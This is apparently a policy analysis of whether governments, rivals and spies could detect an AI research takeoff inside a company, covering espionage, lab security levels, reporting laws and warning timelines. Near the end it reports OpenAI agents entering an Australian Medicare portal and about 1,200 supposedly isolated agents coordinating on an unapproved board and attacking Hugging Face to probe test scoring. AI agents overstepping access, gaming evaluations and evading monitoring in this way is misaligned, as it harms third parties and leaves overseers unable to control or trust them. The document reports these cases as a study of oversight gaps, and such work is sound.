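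Companies have struggled to be believed even when they published numbers. After Anthropic published its coding figures in June 2026 and warned that AI might soon build its own successors, *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message*, in Tom's Hardware, asked whether this was more "marketing hype and bluster". Scientific American reported that critics weren't convinced. A whistleblower who risked a career to contradict an employer would be harder to accuse of advertising, but would probably have fewer figures than Anthropic.

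## What rival states could learn by espionage

A spy in an AI company has an easier task than a whistleblower, because the spy has to convince only an intelligence service, which can check the spy's report against others and ask the spy for more. The service might want to know that the company's progress has sped up, or how, or it might want the model's weights (its internal numbers). Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

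If a rival state learned only that a company had pulled ahead, it would not know how to catch up. If it stole the company's methods, it could use them to improve its own models, after some testing and usually a new training run. If it stole the model's weights, it could run the model as soon as it had set up the chips, even if nobody there understood how the company had made it.

### Why methods are hard to protect

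Weights take up far more space than written descriptions of methods. Two thousand pages of plain text take up about 6 megabytes. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up 2 terabytes, more than 300,000 times as much. At 10 megabits a second, the text would take about five seconds to send and the weights about 19 days. A company can keep its weights on a few machines and limit how much data those machines send out, so a thief has to work slowly or risk setting off an alarm.

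Limits like these can't stop a researcher from remembering an idea. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports that current and former researchers at leading companies commonly believe a single insight can sometimes make training ten times as efficient. The researchers also thought one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes.

A conversation could plausibly transfer changes like the Transformer or Chinchilla rebalancing, since an expert could explain the core of either in a short talk. If recent progress owes more to better data, a conversation would transfer less of it. The listener would learn how the company filtered its data but would still have to build the data set, which can be larger than the model. Fifteen trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, take up about 60 terabytes.

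RAND, an American research institute, has published a report on protecting what it calls algorithmic insights. RAND considers these harder to protect than model weights because they are spread across an organisation, and it lists 44 ways to attack them. It also calls the problem "not intractable" and thinks most leading developers may already take the basic precautions.

### How secrets get out

Each way of spying suits some of these targets better than others:

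| Channel | News of a speed-up | Methods | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited insider | One conversation | Whatever the person understands or can copy | Only with access to the files and a way to move them |
| Network intrusion | Internal messages and test results | Code and research notes | The whole model, if the intruder can reach it and send it out unnoticed |
| Supplier or contractor | Orders, chip use and gossip | Little, unless the supplier handles code | Possible if the supplier hosts the model |
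| Signals collection | Calls, messages and overheard talk | Fragments of discussion | Very unlikely |

States recruit insiders with money, career offers and sometimes threats. Former intelligence officials told Harris and Harris that China pressures people through relatives who still live there. Many AI researchers in the United States have family in China, which makes them possible targets but is not evidence that any of them has passed on secrets. Vetting reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. Peter Williams, a former executive at the defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty in 2025 to stealing trade secrets, according to Arab News' *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (2026).

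American data centers use many Chinese-made parts, some of which have no other source. Harris and Harris warn that China could tamper with these parts to spy on a site. They also mention signals collection, using microphones aimed at offices and equipment that picks up the electromagnetic radiation from computers. Signals collection is probably best suited to learning about a developer's progress, because a few minutes of talk between senior staff could reveal that research had sped up.

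Automated research could make network intrusion more important than recruiting insiders. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, Lohn (2026) points out that stolen blueprints are much less useful without the experience of the engineers who work from them. Companies are now writing that experience down so that AI agents can use it. In a software takeoff, few people might know the methods, which would leave fewer people to recruit. But the agents' logs would contain much of the research, and an intruder could copy them in minutes, while an engineer might need weeks to explain the same material.

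### The case of Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft from an AI company involved Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

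Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors also alleged that while Ding was promoting his company in China, an intern used his Google badge to make him appear to be at the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

Prosecutors charged Ding, a former Google engineer, in March 2024, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on 20 August because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The ruling concerned the months when Ding was uploading files, and he applied to a government talent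 programme in Shanghai only in late 2023.

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than twelve months in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him, Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

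So far, the case has established theft by an insider but not spying by a state. It also shows that such a theft can take little skill. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet Ding kept uploading files for about a year. He was indicted 22 months after he began, though Google may have found out earlier. The defence argued that many of the documents were open to a wide range of Google's employees and contractors, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The argument didn't persuade the jury, but if it is true, it is worrying for anyone who wants to protect methods.

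The information Ding took would help a company build and run a large AI computer. None of the charges concerned how fast Google's models were improving, so the case is weak evidence about whether a spy would notice a software takeoff.

### Claims of deeper penetration

Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government on AI security. For their April 2025 report, they spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including intelligence professionals, former special forces operators, AI researchers and data center executives. They conclude that all the leading American labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has access to their secrets. They recommend assuming that the Chinese government knows every algorithmic secret the labs have and has passed them on to Chinese companies.

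The evidence for this is mostly the judgement of people the report doesn't name. A former defence official with long experience in counterintelligence thought the labs were almost certainly severely penetrated. A former senior intelligence official said China had acquired unpublished Google research and made it widely available to university students. A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws that together would have let someone reach and remove the company's most valuable weights, and said they went unfixed for months.

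OpenAI replied that the claims "appear outdated", Perrigo reports in the TIME article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. He adds that the Harrises had learned of one attack on a leading American company's AI data center in which the attackers stole intellectual property, though they named neither the company nor the attacker. He also quotes Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who notes that criminal gangs have hacked Nvidia and that China's intelligence services are far more capable. Allen's comparison is a good reason to think China could get into an AI lab, but it doesn't show that China has got into all of them.

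A few intrusions are publicly known. In 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Harris and Harris list a Chinese group's attempts to trick OpenAI employees with fake emails, and Chinese state hackers' theft of a Microsoft key that opened customers' encrypted cloud data. Staff would probably use internal messages to discuss a sudden jump in progress, so a hacker who read them could learn of the speed-up without reaching the model weights.

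Lohn, who leads a research team at CSET, makes more limited claims. In his testimony of 30 April 2026, he traced Chinese hacking from the Titan Rain attacks on the American government and defence contractors more than twenty years ago to Operation Aurora, in which hackers stole intellectual property from American technology companies in 2009. He said China also collects data that passes through its telecommunications equipment and recruits people with specialised knowledge.

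Lohn thinks China had limited reasons to steal AI until recently. Leading models now offer an advantage in hacking, and at the time of his testimony China couldn't try out Anthropic's Mythos, so he said it would have to steal the model to learn what it could do. A company that keeps its best model to itself therefore makes copying through distillation harder but gives foreign states more reason to break in.

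Lohn also sees reasons why China might not make such a theft its highest priority. Chinese companies compete mainly by offering cheap models that are good enough for many uses, and Beijing blocks American AI services and worries about depending on foreign technology. An intelligence service that focused on chips and manufacturing could miss a speed-up in research. Lohn adds that AI could make China much better at breaking into networks, though he called this risk "more hypothetical than realized".

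### How well the companies protect themselves

In their 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, most of them at RAND, set out five security levels for model weights. A company at Level 1 can stop amateurs. At Level 3 it can stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and at Level 4 most routine operations by the leading cyber powers. Level 5 is for a company that one of those powers has made a top-priority target. The study identifies 38 separate methods of attack and estimates how feasible each would be for different attackers, according to Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote it.

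AI companies don't publicly rate themselves on this scale, according to the speaker in *Security*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker estimated that most leading labs had just about finished Level 2 and were working towards Level 3, with perhaps some Level 4 measures at the most advanced ones. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly Level 3. Neither estimate comes from a published inspection, but *After Mythos*, from the policy institute IAPS, also judges that most leading companies are vulnerable to highly capable states.

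Anthropic applies its own standard, ASL-3, to all its models. In 2025 the standard covered organised criminals, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not a state that devised a new attack for the purpose. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's rewritten policy extends protection against insiders and recommends RAND's Level 4 for the industry. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the nearest thing to a self-assessment, lists theft of its models among the areas where the company must "quickly and dramatically improve" its preparedness.

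No company appears to be close to Level 5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that the best current practice at leading AI organisations doesn't reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first version of a standard for data centers that might reach it. These levels describe what a company could plausibly withstand, so a lab at Level 3 could still go years without a successful attack by a state. But a company whose research was taking off would be an obvious target for the kind of operation that Level 3 isn't meant to stop.

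Better security also slows research. One former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the company's leaders knew China could breach its security but worried more about losing the race. He was guessing at their motives, but a company in a takeoff would face the same choice between security and speed, and it would lose more progress with each week of delay than a company does today.

### What DeepSeek's surprise shows

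American officials also have to watch Chinese companies, and they seem to have missed at least one important development. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, which cost much less to develop than leading American models. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) quotes a report by The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations "professed to have been surprised". The Cipher Brief inferred that the intelligence agencies had not warned them about DeepSeek's progress.

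That inference may be right, but policymakers can also be surprised because they ignored a warning or didn't understand it. The episode is better evidence of a failure to judge software progress than of a failure to find a secret. In December 2024, a month before R1 came out, DeepSeek published a paper on V3, the model on which it built R1. The paper described three fairly simple techniques that Harris and Harris credit with a more than tenfold gain in efficiency.

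With R1, DeepSeek was catching up with a kind of model that OpenAI had already shown, and it announced the result itself. R1 therefore wasn't a hidden lead, and we can't infer from the surprise it caused how long a Chinese company could keep a model secret. The surprise does suggest that officials who had judged Chinese companies mainly by their chips would have underestimated them.

According to an AI Frontiers article, Chinese labs would probably be harder to penetrate than American ones. China has fewer limits on domestic surveillance, which makes it easier to catch foreign spies, and its leading AI companies have close ties to the state. China might also spread false information to make its progress look slower than it is. These expectations are reasonable, though the article gives no examples of American attempts to spy on a Chinese lab. American analysts can download and test the many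 models that Chinese companies release openly, but they would lose this advantage if a company that was pulling ahead stopped releasing its best models.

### Whether theft ends a lead

A spy who can find out about a lead can often copy some of the work behind it. AI Frontiers describes how hard it is to separate spying to monitor a rival from stealing its secrets to get ahead. This suggests that a company penetrated by spies can't hide its lead or keep it for long.

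Even if spies discover a lead, it can remain hidden from everyone else. An intelligence service would usually keep quiet about what it had found, because the company would otherwise close the gap in its security. The Chinese government might then know about a takeoff at an American company while the public, rival companies and the American government did not.

Whether the lead lasts depends on how quickly the thief can use what it steals. Suppose a Chinese company needs a month to put stolen weights to work and three months to train a new model with a stolen method. The American company keeps improving in the meantime:

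| American company's software doubles every | Gap when the stolen weights are in use | Gap when the stolen method is in use |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 1 month | 2 times | 8 times |
| 10 days | 8 times | about 500 times |

In a fast takeoff, a delay that would matter little at an ordinary pace would leave even a thief with complete access far behind, just as it would someone copying lawfully. The table also does not account for any shortage of chips.

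America's nuclear monopoly outlasted the Soviet penetration of the Manhattan Project, although Feith claims in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, his 2026 testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, that it lasted only as long as Soviet spies needed to get in. The spies had penetrated the project before the first American test in July 1945, but the Soviet Union didn't test a bomb until August 1949. It had the design but still had to produce the plutonium. Stolen model weights would be more immediately useful than a bomb design if the thief already had enough chips to run them.

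More recent evidence is harder to interpret. Harris and Harris advise assuming that China already had every American algorithmic secret in April 2025. A year later, Lohn said that Chinese models had tended to be about half a year behind. If China did have all the secrets, they weren't enough to close the gap, possibly because it was short of chips. It's also possible that fewer secrets had leaked than Harris and Harris assumed, which would mean they overstated how thoroughly the labs had been penetrated.

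Theft would shrink a lead most if the stolen model could do AI research itself. Harris and Harris note that code and training techniques can matter as much as weights, at least until AI does most of the research. After that, a thief could use the stolen model to rediscover the methods. But by the rule from Davidson and Houlden's simulation, a thief with a tenth of the American company's chips would improve its software only about a quarter as fast, so the gap would start to widen again right after the theft.

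### What Washington may not collect

Unlike Chinese agencies, American intelligence agencies face legal limits on spying on American companies. Harris and Harris conclude that at any given time, the Chinese government may know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the US government does. A former researcher told them that the US government "doesn't really know what's going on in the labs" and that companies were trying to stop technical staff from talking to it.

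This could well happen, but the law is only part of the reason. Officials can legally ask a company for its results or make disclosure a condition of a contract. Harris and Harris heard about private training runs as early as 2020, when they were independent researchers with friends in the industry. An official with the same friends could legally have heard about them too.

Feith puts more of the blame on how the US government is organised. He argues that it has no systematic way to notice when a private company has become important enough for foreign spies to target, and that it too often finds out when the company wins a defence contract or discovers a break-in. He is thinking mainly of start-ups. Officials already know about companies as large as OpenAI and Google, but would have difficulty learning about a sudden change inside them.

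American agencies can also spy on China's intelligence services and might discover what those services had learned from an American lab. The US government would then learn of an American takeoff through Chinese intelligence, probably late and without the details. The Chinese government is less likely to need foreign intelligence to learn about its own companies, because China's leading AI firms must assist the state whenever it asks.

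## What companies tell governments about unreleased models

American AI companies decide much of what the US government learns about their unreleased models, and in 2026 some of those models were well ahead of anything the public could use. METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, Anthropic presented the model in early April and stressed its hacking abilities as the reason for releasing it in phases. The public first got a model of the same class, Fable, in June, roughly three months after METR's test. Anthropic's staff had probably used Mythos Preview for some time before METR saw it.

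On 6 October 2026, OpenAI also published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, The Next Web reported. The same model had produced OpenAI's claim in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, so the company had been using it for at least a few weeks. Mathematicians could check the results, many of which came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. But they could not test the model on anything else, or tell from the manuscripts when OpenAI had finished training it or how much better it was than OpenAI's previous model.

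Both companies chose to publicise what their models could do. A company that chose not to would have to tell governments only what the law requires.

### California's reports on internal use

California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier models", meaning broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of such models. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

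The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to help make a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. A sudden rise in the pace of research isn't on this list, so it would appear in a summary only if the company judged that it made one of these outcomes more likely.

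A company might well make that judgement. The act requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. Anthropic has a threshold for dramatic progress driven by AI, so it would have reason to assess the risk as it approached that threshold. But each developer writes its own plan, and a developer whose plan set no threshold for research speed could send truthful quarterly summaries that left out the speed-up.

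Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model when they deploy it. The act defines deployment as making a model available to third parties, excluding access given mainly for development or evaluation, so a model that stays inside the company never needs a public report. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments to the bill removed internal-use assessments from public disclosure.

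The summaries of internal use may reach few government officials. California's Office of Emergency Services has to limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the public can't obtain the summaries through a records request. SB 53 lets state officials pass incident reports and employees' reports to the federal government, but the clause doesn't mention these summaries. A few state officials could therefore learn of a dangerous internal model before anyone in the federal government did.

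The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. If the federal government wanted to keep a project secret, it could try to use this exception to stop reports to the state. It would know about the project, but California and the public might not.

Employees protected by SB 53's whistleblower section could disclose what the summaries omit. A developer may not punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, or use a contract to prevent such reports. The same protection applies to reports of violations of the act. But the section covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who ran experiments and saw the pace of progress double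 might not qualify, and legislators removed contractors from the section. California's general whistleblower law still protects other staff who report a violation, but faster progress isn't a violation.

Even a complete report could arrive late. In the earlier example with r = 1.2, software improves about 11-fold in the first three months, so a takeoff that began just after one summary could be far along by the next.

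Software progress could take a model out of the law's reach, as with the training limits in proposed treaties, because the 10^26 threshold counts only the computation used in training. If training became ten times as efficient, a company could build a new model as capable as one that had just met the threshold while staying well below it. If the company instead kept improving an existing frontier model, the law would still apply, since further training counts toward the total. California's Department of Technology must review the definition every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed the threshold today, and analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027.

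### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, which the New York State Senate has published, requires the same quarterly summaries but sends them to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which must approve any other schedule. The office may also share the summaries with other government bodies, so federal agencies are more likely to see them than under California's law.

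New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to file a statement naming their main owners and a contact person before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. This would help a regulator learn that a little-known developer exists. But the act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A company that trained an internal model in Texas and let only its staff in California use it could argue that it owed New York no report. SB 53 has no such limit, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

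Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) highlights the annual independent audits, which begin in 2028 and which neither of the other states requires. An auditor who could read internal records would be much harder to mislead than an official who receives only a summary. But the audits check whether a company has met its obligations, so an auditor who noticed that research had doubled in speed might have no reason to record it.

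Illinois's law and California's SB 53 both require large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and inform directors every quarter. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, cites these requirements in describing Illinois's whistleblower rules as stronger than California's, even though both states have them. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

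### The EU AI Act and models that stay inside

The European Union's AI Act can require companies to notify regulators about a model well before its release. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model meets the act's threshold for high-impact capabilities, or once the provider knows that it will. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets the threshold. Providers of these models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

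It is debatable whether any of this applies to a model that a company never sells. The act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market or puts an AI system into service, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. An explanatory recital adds that the duties should not apply to a company's own model used for purely internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But the recital's next sentence says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

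A company could argue that the research exclusion was written for models that do AI research. The Commission could reply that the model helps to build products sold in Europe, so its use isn't purely internal. The company's argument seems stronger for a model used only in experiments, since recitals, which explain a law, can't override its articles. It weakens once the model writes code for a commercial service. Either way, faster research would not in itself require a notice.

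| Law | Who receives reports | Reports on risk from internal use | Deadline for serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | 15 days after discovery |
| New York RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Every three months, or on a schedule the office agrees to | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one occurred |
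| Illinois SB 315 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incidents also to the attorney general | Regular summaries | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | European Commission, through its AI Office | No regular summaries | Without undue delay |

The American state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Congress had passed no equivalent by early December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would require companies to report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organisations. It would also have barred new state obligations on the same subjects. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors, Representative Lori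 Trahan, proposed on 19 November to let stricter state laws stand. *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes an earlier draft that would have gone further by giving licensed auditors full access to a company's records, staff and systems every six months. A fast takeoff could still happen almost entirely between two of these audits.

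### Testing before release

The U.S. government relies on voluntary testing. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its agreements cover testing for national security risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Before GPT-6 Astra was released, Britain's AI Security Institute tested it with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off, The Next Web reported. Officials can learn from tests like these what an unreleased model can do, but they can't tell from a single test how fast the company's models are improving.

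In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*. The order left the director of the National Security Agency to decide how much training compute would bring a model under the order. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) reported that the government had not set up the process by late June and that companies were unsure which agency was in charge.

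The system worked loosely in its first cases. Anthropic had reportedly worked with officials to find security flaws in Fable, and the officials did not object when it announced the release. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports that the government then issued an export control order on 12 June, and Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, after showing officials what the model could do. Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer.

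Officials therefore learned about strong models before the public could use them. But both companies came to the government because they wanted to release their models. The 30-day period and the approval of customers would not apply to a company with no plans to release its best model. After June, such a company would also have a new reason to keep the model internal, because it had seen the government restrict two competitors' products. It is hard to say how much that reason would weigh against lost sales, since both companies kept working to get their models released.

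### Evaluators, auditors and the White House accord

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and estimated the company's rate of progress. None of these tests or reporting laws requires such an estimate, and METR was there only because Anthropic had invited it. In September, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to have outside evaluators work inside the company. If several companies hosted evaluators on similar terms, the evaluators could compare the companies' rates of progress.

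The White House accord is a weaker arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. They agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, maintain an internal team to check the controls, engage an independent external auditor and have a board committee oversee the results. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the internal team and the auditor report to that committee. The accord is voluntary, and these reports don't go to the government.

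The controls focus on hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models gaining unauthorized access to systems. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so results from different companies may not be comparable. The companies have promised to meet regularly to set standards, which may eventually help.

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials met the accord's signatories on 3 December and announced deadlines for putting it into practice. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have the board committees meet by the January date. At the meeting, both sides repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography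 posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Officials had evidently learned enough about some discoveries to assess them, whether or not the companies had a formal duty to report them.

Chinese companies may tell their government more, though mostly in private. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, one of several writers on Chinese technology says that developers talk regularly with regulators and would probably seek informal approval before releasing a model as capable as Mythos, because they would fear a crackdown. The same writer says the government doesn't seem to check new releases for hacking or biological capabilities, and thinks Kimi K3 came out without close scrutiny. Another points out that the people with enough expertise to brief officials also have a stake in the AI race. These are informed guesses, but they suggest that Beijing, too, could depend on companies to tell it what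 models they have.

### Two delays in 2026

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days later, on 10 September. The dates don't show how much of that time passed before OpenAI noticed. The full delay was almost as long as the three months between California's quarterly summaries.

The disclosure, which came almost three months late, showed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a live government system and that the company's safeguards hadn't stopped it. Someone following OpenAI's progress couldn't have learned from it how capable the best internal model was, or whether the company's research had sped up.

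California's incident rules might not have made the report faster. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident generally must involve death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York uses the same definition. Entering a portal without permission would not qualify unless the agent had also caused such harm or deceived its developer in this way. Even then, the developer would report to a state office, and neither law requires anyone to notify a foreign government.

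The delay was shorter after the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but the attack raised more doubts about what OpenAI knew. OpenAI's agents broke in between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents had probably carried it out until 20 July, nine days after the attack began.

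METR's investigation, published on 26 August, revealed much more about the internal system. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI thought were isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board it hadn't approved, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's scoring worked. Outsiders learned that a large group of agents could coordinate for days without OpenAI stopping them. They got this account 44 days after the attack ended, because OpenAI let METR investigate.

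The reporting deadlines would have made little difference in the first nine days, because they are counted from when the developer discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one has occurred. If the attack had qualified as an incident and OpenAI had first suspected its agents on 20 July, New York's rule would have required a report by 23 July and California's by 4 August. A company that doesn't notice what its agents are doing can report an incident late without breaking either rule.

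Hugging Face could raise the alarm before OpenAI did because the agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. If they had instead spent those days improving OpenAI's training methods on OpenAI's chips, there would have been no victim to report it.

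## Whether a warning would come in time and be believed

A takeoff inside a company's own data centers would have no outside victim, but someone might still notice a sign of it, such as a remark from an employee or an odd figure in the accounts. For the sign to make a difference, an outsider has to obtain the evidence (collection), work out what it means (analysis) and persuade people in power that it is true (judgement). Those people then have to choose what to do (decision) and carry it out (response).

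### From first sign to response

There is no good record of how long these stages take for AI, so these ranges are rough estimates based on comparable cases:

| Stage | Fast | Middle | Slow | Comparable case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 1 week | 6 weeks | 4 months | Anthropic's third-quarter results came out four months after the quarter began |
| Analysis | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 3 months | METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic |
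| Judgement | 1 week | 3 weeks | 3 months | Some American officials doubted the first Soviet atomic test |
| Decision | 1 week | 3 weeks | 2 months | Washington restricted Fable less than two weeks after its release |
| Response | 1 week | 8 weeks | 6 months | Signatories of the White House accord have three months from signing to hire auditors |
| Total | 6 weeks | 6 months | 18 months | |

The Soviet test shows how quickly the first three stages can go. The bomb exploded on 29 August 1949, and President Truman announced it on 23 September, 25 days later. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute describes how British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters in the days and weeks after the explosion. Even with this physical evidence, some senior officials "did not believe, or did not want to believe" that the American monopoly was over, and their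 colleagues had to show them more intelligence. According to the article, there will probably be nothing comparable to the filter samples for AI, and people would accept only gradually that superintelligence had arrived.

In the earlier example with r = 1.2, software improves 2.7-fold in six weeks and nearly 600-fold in six months. A government that needed only six weeks to respond could act while the leader's advantage was still small. One that needed six months, the middle estimate, would act just before the software reached a thousandfold gain. If r were 0.8, software would improve only about 21-fold in six months and would take another year and a half to reach a thousandfold gain.

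A build-out leaves much more time to respond. Google took 28 months from clearing land at Omaha to running the first building, so a response that took 18 months from the clearing would have come ten months before the building opened. But an observer who first learned of the site from its construction permit had only a year, so the same response would have come six months after the opening.

Officials can shorten some stages by preparing for them, for example by agreeing on what evidence they would act on. The response also depends on who makes it. The developer's own government can call the company or order it to stop. A rival company would usually need a new training run of about three months, and a foreign state would have to negotiate, steal the technology or attack.

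Judgement may be the hardest stage to speed up, because leaders often already have a reason to dismiss a warning. In September 2026 President Trump called warnings of an AI threat a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. A Carnegie scholar told CBS that Beijing sees calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. A warning about a particular takeoff would meet the same suspicion, though neither government was reacting to evidence of one.

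A crisis could leave far less time than any of these estimates allows. American and Chinese security experts warn in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network. Leaders might then have minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

### How much one signal is worth

Suppose analysts think there is a 5 percent chance that a company is in a takeoff in a given quarter. They then learn that it has stopped hiring researchers while buying more compute. Suppose this happens in 60 percent of real takeoffs and 10 percent of ordinary quarters. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a takeoff is now

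(0.05 × 0.60) ÷ (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.030 ÷ 0.125 = 24 percent

Out of 1,000 such quarters, 50 would be takeoffs and 950 would be ordinary. The signal would appear in 30 of the takeoffs and 95 of the ordinary quarters, so about three alarms in four would be false. A second, independent signal of the same quality would appear in 18 of those 30 takeoffs and in 9 or 10 of the 95 false alarms. If both signals appeared, the chance of a takeoff would therefore rise to about 65 percent.

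All these inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on the starting probability. An official who began at 1 percent would reach only 6 percent after the first signal and 27 percent after both. Two officials with different starting probabilities could therefore read the same file, reason correctly and still disagree about whether to believe the warning.

Signals from one company are often not independent, because they can have the same ordinary cause. For example, strong sales could leave a company short of chips, leading it to tighten usage limits and pay high prices for extra capacity. If the second signal follows the first in half of false alarms and 80 percent of takeoffs, the two together raise the probability of a takeoff to only 34 percent. Separate news reports can also come from a single leaker.

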